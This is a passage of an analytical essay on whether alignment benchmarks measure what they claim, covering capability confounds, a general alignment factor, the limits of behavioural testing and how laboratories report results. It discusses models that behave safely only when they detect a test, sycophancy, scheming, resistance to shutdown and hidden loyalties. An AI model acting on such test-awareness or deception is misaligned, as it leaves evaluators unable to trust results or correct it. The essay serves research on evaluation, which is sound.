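Jacobs and Wallach also warn against checking a measure only against others that share its faults. US courts use software called COMPAS to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime, and it counts a new arrest as a new crime. Its scores would probably agree with those of other tools that count arrests, but that wouldn't show that any of them measures crime. Two alignment benchmarks can likewise agree only because the same language model grades the answers to both. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies their framework to language models used as judges.

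Some disputes about measures are about what people want to measure. Journalists found that COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending, wrongly rated Black defendants as high risk more often than white defendants. The company that makes it replied that a high-risk rating was equally likely to be right for either group. Researchers then showed that no such tool can be fair in both ways if the groups reoffend at different rates. Jacobs and Wallach describe this as a disagreement about values that people were arguing in statistical terms. "Alignment" is at least as contested as "fairness", so nobody can judge whether an alignment benchmark works until its makers say which ideal of alignment they are testing.

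### What existing benchmarks pick up

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, asked whether safety benchmarks measure anything apart from how capable a model is. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores that varies most from one model to the next. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation in the 12 tests, and they used it as each model's capabilities score. Finally they correlated it with the models' results on safety benchmarks, scored so that higher always means safer. Some of the results were:

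| Benchmark | What a high score should show | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral considerations | .82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | .81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer | .79 |
| Chatbot Arena | Giving answers that users vote for | .62 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | .33 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting tricks that elicit harmful help | −.31 |
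| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding power-seeking and harm in text games | −.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer the user prefers | −.67 |

The capability tests had an average correlation of .68 with one another. MT-Bench, the test in Tunstall and colleagues' table, is therefore tied to capability at least as closely as an ordinary capability test. About half of the safety benchmarks were also closely tied to capability. Ren and colleagues use the term "safetywashing" for presenting an improvement in capability as progress on safety. They also found that some of the best models with only pretraining beat many chat models on MT-Bench, so a high score isn't good evidence that a model has had preference training.

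The correlations don't prove that these benchmarks measure only capability. A more knowledgeable model may really repeat fewer misconceptions, and companies that can afford the largest models may also spend the most on alignment. But if a developer can raise a score just by making a model bigger, a higher score is weak evidence that the model is better aligned with what people want. Sycophancy got worse as models became more capable, at least among these models from 2024 and earlier, so more capable models don't behave better in every way.

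Ren and colleagues go further and conclude that alignment theory is a counterproductive guide to research. This doesn't follow from their data. They showed that scores on two popular tests of human preference mostly track capability, and they acknowledge that if the failures theorists worry about persist in more capable models, current benchmarks don't capture them. These findings are a reason to find better benchmarks, but not to give up on the goal the benchmarks are meant to measure.

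A small change in the formula can change what a benchmark measures. A model is well calibrated if, for example, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, had a correlation of .96 with accuracy among chat models, because it also improves when a model is right more often. A formula that isolates calibration error had a correlation of only .20 with accuracy. A developer could report either measure as "calibration".

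Few benchmark makers check for such problems. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences, about one in twelve of them on alignment. Most papers defined what they were measuring, but 48% of those definitions were contested, such as the definition of "harmlessness". Only 53% of the papers gave any evidence that their benchmark was valid, and only 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models. In 12%, all the test items came from easily available data. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.

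When two people reviewed the same paper, their agreement was only moderate, averaging .52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out tests that companies release without submitting them to a conference. Even with these limitations, the finding that nearly half the papers give no evidence of validity shows a serious problem in the field.

Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations. Benchmark makers should define what they are measuring, prevent other skills from affecting the score, and choose items that represent the whole task. They should report the weaknesses of any data they reuse, check whether the items appeared in models' training data, and use statistics to compare models. They should also study the errors models make and explain why the score supports their claims. For a test of honesty, studying the errors would mean finding out how many false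 answers came from a lack of knowledge rather than dishonesty.

Even a well-made benchmark can lose its value once developers compete on it. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, treats this as the same kind of problem as over-optimizing a reward model. It cites an analysis of 60 widely used benchmarks, 29 of which could no longer distinguish well between the best models.

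### Honesty and politeness measured twice

Suppose a laboratory wants to check a preference score with Campbell and Fiske's method. It has 60 models and wants to know whether raters can judge honesty. Raters compare pairs of answers and pick the more honest one, and in separate sessions they pick the more polite one.

The laboratory also measures both traits without raters. To check honesty, researchers ask each model a factual question in neutral terms, then ask it again when a different answer would please the user, and count how often the model changes its story. To check politeness, someone counts thanks, apologies and insults using a fixed list. The correlations might follow either of these patterns:

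| Measures compared | Pattern 1 | Pattern 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty by raters and honesty by check | .65 | .15 |
| Politeness by raters and politeness by check | .60 | .60 |
| Honesty by raters and politeness by raters | .30 | .80 |
| Honesty by raters and politeness by check | .20 | .55 |

Pattern 1 supports using the raters' honesty score, because that score agrees fairly well with a check that works in a completely different way, and much less with either measure of politeness. The raters' honesty score shares about 42% of its variation (the squared correlation) with the other honesty measure, but only 4% with the list of polite words.

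In Pattern 2, the raters' honesty score shares 2% of its variation with the honesty check and 30% with the list of polite words, so the raters seem to be rewarding politeness. A developer who trained a model on these scores would probably get a more polite model, and its rising score would look like progress in honesty.

Before blaming the raters, the laboratory should rule out a faulty honesty check. The check may be as unreliable as the word test in Campbell and Fiske's data. Even a reliable check may measure something other than honesty, such as how well a model remembers its earlier answers. A third method would help settle this, such as asking models about facts that the researchers had planted in the models' instructions.

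If all four correlations were instead about .8, honesty and politeness might really go together in these models, or something else might be raising every score.

### A general factor in alignment scores

Real alignment tests have produced something close to this last pattern. In *Pressure Reveals Character*, Petrova and Burden (2026) tested 24 models on 37 behaviours, grouped under honesty, safety, non-manipulation, robustness, corrigibility (accepting correction and shutdown) and scheming. They used 904 scenarios, many of which run over several turns and give good behaviour a downside. In one, a user presents a business plan with flawed finances and, when the model criticizes it, mentions having been through a startup accelerator. The model passes if it stands by its criticism.

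Claude Opus 4.5, one of the 24 models, graded every conversation on a scale of 1 to 5, including its own. On 50 test scenarios, its grades had a correlation of .84 with the average scores of human raters. Claude and the human raters agreed much less about which of the listed faults a conversation contained, so they often gave similar scores for different reasons.

The models passed between 43% and 90% of the scenarios. All of them were post-trained assistants, so knowing that a model has been post-trained helps little in predicting where it falls in this range.

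Models that did well on one behaviour tended to do well on the others. The average correlation between behaviours was .54, and in a principal component analysis, one component accounted for 60% of the variation and the next for 8%. Petrova and Burden liken this to *g*, the general factor in intelligence research, which reflects the tendency of people who do well on one mental test to do well on others. They suggest that alignment may be a single construct, and that a few well-chosen behaviours could stand in for the rest.

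A general factor shows only that scores rise and fall together. Across a country's towns, the numbers of dentists, violin teachers and swimming pools per person probably rise and fall together too, because some towns are richer, but dentistry and violin teaching are still different activities.

Several things could play the part of wealth here. One is capability. Across the 19 models with a published score on a general capability index, that score correlated at .72 with the alignment factor, so the two share about 52% of their variation. Another is effort, which Petrova and Burden mention, since a company that works hard on honesty probably also works hard on privacy and resistance to jailbreaks. A third is the judge. One model graded all 37 behaviours, and if it scores a certain careful tone more highly, a model with that tone would gain on every one. Petrova and Burden found negligible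 favouritism by Claude towards Claude models, but that doesn't rule out a bias towards a style that several companies' models share.

Because there were fewer models than behaviours, the factor might also look different in another sample. Self-preservation was the only behaviour that didn't fit, with a loading of −.11 on the general factor. Petrova and Burden see a possible tension between persisting with a goal and accepting shutdown, but with only 24 models, a loading that small is hard to distinguish from no relationship.

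Better evidence for a single construct would come from changing one behaviour and seeing whether the others change in the same model. Betley and colleagues provided evidence of this kind when they found that training on insecure code also produced hateful and deceptive answers. This suggests that some bad behaviours have a common cause inside a model, although it doesn't show that all 37 do. Petrova and Burden also want to find out whether their scores predict incident reports and user complaints, which would test predictive validity.

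An overall score can hide important differences even if the factor is real. The top model, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, averaged 4.88 on safety but 4.03 on robustness, and a company worried about jailbreaks would need to know the robustness score. The 24 models' scores for protecting privacy ranged from 1.22 to a perfect 5.

### What a finite set of tests can't settle

People who test a model see a limited number of conversations and want to infer how it would behave in all the others. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) sets out conditions under which this inference can't work.

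His example is a program that crosses a grid containing lava. In all 1,000 test layouts, blue guardrails mark the safe path. In real use, the guardrails appear only half the time. One version of the program always avoids the lava. Another follows the safe path when it sees guardrails and takes a risky shortcut through the lava when it doesn't. The two versions behave identically in every test, so no analysis of the results could tell them apart.

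The general theorem makes three assumptions:

- The tester observes behaviour in only a finite set of situations.
- Some of the possible policies can respond to clues that are correlated with being tested.
- At least two of the possible policies behave the same in all the tested situations and differently elsewhere.

The tests therefore can't identify which of those policies the model has. If two policies give every response in the tests with the same probability, they produce every possible set of results with the same probability, so no rule for interpreting the results can distinguish them.

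The result depends mostly on the third assumption, which already supposes two policies that the tests can't distinguish. Santos-Grueiro says that the result is conditional and that behavioural tests are still useful. The second assumption makes the problem more pressing for AI than for something like a bridge, because models may behave differently when they detect a test.

He also derives a limit on how large this difference can be. Let $I$ be the information that a model's surroundings give it about whether it is in a test, measured in natural units. The probability of any response can then differ between tests and real use by at most

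$$\sqrt{2I}$$

If $I$ is 0.02, the difference is at most 20 percentage points. If nothing distinguishes tests from use, the difference is zero. Testers therefore have good reason to make their tests look like ordinary work. But even perfectly realistic tests can miss rare failures. If a model does something terrible once in a million conversations, 10,000 test conversations have about a 1% chance of including it.

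No finite set of measurements identifies a law of physics uniquely either. But physicists know enough about why metals expand to dismiss a theory that heated copper expands at every temperature they have tested and shrinks at all the others. For AI, some of this background knowledge has to come from how the developer trained the model. A tester who finds thousands of documents about secret loyalties in the training data should take the possibility of a hidden loyalty more seriously than one who finds none. Santos-Grueiro suggests examining a model's internal structure as well as its answers, but notes that nobody has yet shown which internal features correspond to robust alignment.

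### From a model to the product built on it

People mostly meet a model as part of a product, with instructions, memory, search tools and a screen around it. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, think this makes a model's own test scores a poor basis for claims about how it will serve people. They write the behaviour of a deployed system as

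$$B = f(M, S, C)$$

where $M$ is the model, $S$ is everything built around it, and $C$ is the setting, including who uses it and who supervises it.

Suppose two hospitals use the same model to advise doctors on drug interactions. In one, the model answers the question as asked, while in the other, the software requires it to collect the patient's history, allergies and current medicines first. The second system may catch a danger that the first misses. The model's training and benchmark scores would be the same in both hospitals, so they couldn't explain why one hospital's patients were safer.

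Vishwarupe and colleagues had two outside coders examine 16 benchmarks for eight features that matter when people work with an AI. None scored whether an answer helps the user check it, for example by citing a source or admitting uncertainty. Only one even partly assessed whether users can steer how the model reaches its answer. Even a benchmark that drew on more than a million logs of real conversations with chatbots graded only a single response each time.

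They then tested three models in four set-ups each and had coders rate 180 transcripts without knowing which set-up had produced them. One set-up instructed the model to help the user verify its answer, which raised Claude Opus 4.7's score for doing so from 0.42 to 2, the maximum. GPT-4o scored 0.33 in all four set-ups. Developers therefore have to retest an instruction on each new model, even if it worked well on another. Each combination of model and set-up had only 15 transcripts, but the effect on Claude was too large to be due to chance.

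Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that the clicks and completed tasks companies already track show whether a product serves the company's aims, but may not show whether users can tell when it is wrong. Their eight features come mostly from research on how people use computers, and they accept that researchers with different concerns would have chosen others. By Christiano's definition, a model that tries to help but cites no sources is badly designed but still aligned, so some of what they found missing may not be part of alignment.

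Their practical suggestion is still sound despite these objections. They want developers to publish an alignment profile instead of a single alignment score. The profile would include evidence about the model, evidence about its interactions with users, an account of how the results change with the set-up, and a statement of which uses the evidence covers. A hospital could then see whether anyone had tested a system like its own.

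### Alignment as success on requirements nobody trained for

*Alignment via Generalization*, by Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Amnon Shashua, is the most mathematical of the recent proposals. It builds on "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning, a standard machine learning theory of when success on a sample of examples carries over to new examples. In their framework, Aligned-PAC, they ask when success on a sample of requirements carries over to new requirements.

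A requirement has three parts. A loss $\ell$ measures how bad the behaviour of a model $h$ is on an example $x$, a distribution $D$ specifies which examples count, and a threshold $\tau$ sets the acceptable average loss. For example, a requirement might be that the model points out arithmetic mistakes in business plans. The loss is 1 if the model misses the mistake and 0 if it mentions it, $D$ covers plans with such mistakes, and a threshold of 0.05 means that the model may miss one in twenty.

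The developer's full intention is represented by a distribution $T$ over many such requirements. The aim is to make this probability small:

$$\Pr_{(\ell, D, \tau)\sim T}\Big[\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\big[\ell(h,x)\big] > \tau\;\Big]$$

This is the chance that the model fails a requirement picked at random from $T$. Because each requirement has its own threshold, a model can't make up for failing one by exceeding another. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua give the example of a self-driving car that predicts human steering slightly better on wide, empty roads but handles rare hazards worse. Its average loss may be lower even though it is far more dangerous.

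They define a misalignment gap to measure how far training success overstates success in general. For each requirement, they square the amount by which the model's average loss exceeds the threshold, or count zero if the model passes. The gap is the average of these values over all the requirements in $T$ minus the average over the ones used in training. If a model meets every training requirement but exceeds the threshold by 0.2 on half of the requirements in $T$, the gap is $0.5 \times 0.2^2 = 0.02$. A gap of zero isn't enough for alignment, because a model that does equally badly on both sets of requirements also has a gap of zero.

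They also prove a guarantee for a simple test. The tester draws new requirements at random from $T$, tries the model on fresh examples of each, and accepts it only if its average loss is within the threshold every time. Suppose the tester wants to reject models that miss more than a share $\epsilon$ of all requirements by more than a margin $\gamma$, and accepts a probability $\delta$ of letting such a model through. It is enough to use

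$$n = \left\lceil \frac{2\ln(1/\delta)}{\epsilon} \right\rceil \text{ requirements and } k = \left\lceil \frac{\ln 2}{2\gamma^2} \right\rceil \text{ examples of each}$$

With $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ both at 0.05 and $\gamma$ at 0.1, the tester needs 120 requirements and 35 examples of each, or 4,200 examples. Testing a requirement with 35 examples reveals a serious failure, if there is one, at least half the time. If more than 5% of requirements have serious failures, each requirement drawn has at least a 2.5% chance of revealing one, so the model has less than a 5% chance of passing all 120. A good model can still fail by chance, especially if its true loss is close to a threshold.

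The guarantee doesn't depend on how the developer made the model. It would apply to a model trained by RLHF and to one that was only pretrained, as long as the tester drew the requirements independently and the developer didn't use the results to choose between models.

It is compatible with Santos-Grueiro's theorem because it guarantees less. It allows some requirements to fail and some chance of error, and it covers only requirements that $T$ could produce. If $T$ doesn't include the situations without guardrails, the program that runs through lava will pass.

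The hardest problem is therefore how to choose $T$, which Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua leave open. A thousand nearly identical requirements may miss an important part of what people want, an example of what Messick calls construct underrepresentation. The probabilities in $T$ also determine how much each requirement counts, so choosing them involves a value judgment. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua suggest having an AI propose requirements, but warn that it may share blind spots with the model being tested.

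They also don't explain how many requirements a developer must train on before a model will meet new ones. They do give a method that repeatedly retrains a model with more weight on the requirements it is failing, and they prove that the resulting collection of models together meets all the training requirements. The proof assumes that one model could meet every requirement by a margin, and that ordinary training reliably finds a good enough model at each step. Either assumption may fail when the requirements conflict, as helpfulness and harmlessness sometimes do.

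### How laboratories report alignment

When a company releases a major model, it usually publishes a system card, which describes how it tested the model and what it found. In 2025 Anthropic began to include an alignment assessment of the trained model in its system cards. Researchers had another AI try to provoke bad behaviour in conversations, read transcripts themselves, and studied the model's internal activity. Outside organizations also tested the model.

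Combining evidence in this way makes sense if the methods fail for different reasons. An AI that tries to provoke bad behaviour in a model can test thousands of situations but may overlook faults it shares with that model. A person reading transcripts may notice an odd pattern that nobody thought to score, as OpenAI's expert testers did with the flattering version of GPT-4o. Examining the internals of two models that give similar answers might reveal a difference between them. But if the same AI both writes the scenarios and grades the responses, the results are weaker evidence than two independent tests would be.

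Independent researchers now use similar methods. Petrova and Burden took some of their 37 behaviours from system cards and generated many of their scenarios with Petri and Bloom, two openly available tools for automated testing. This lets them compare different companies' models on the same scenarios, a comparison that one company's system card usually can't provide.

Developers also choose which results to report. Ren and colleagues criticize Google DeepMind for presenting scores on one version of a bias test, BBQ Disambiguated, as evidence of safety. Scores on this version correlated with capability at .77, and the test's makers included it only for comparison with the version that detects bias.

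Ulurmak and Kurban write that a system card can be authoritative about the tests a company says it ran without being independent evidence that its model is safer than another. They found no single set of safety tests that companies apply consistently to all the leading models. Companies differ in the attacks they try, how many attempts they allow and who judges the answers, so a higher rate of bad behaviour in one company's card may only mean that the company looked harder for it.
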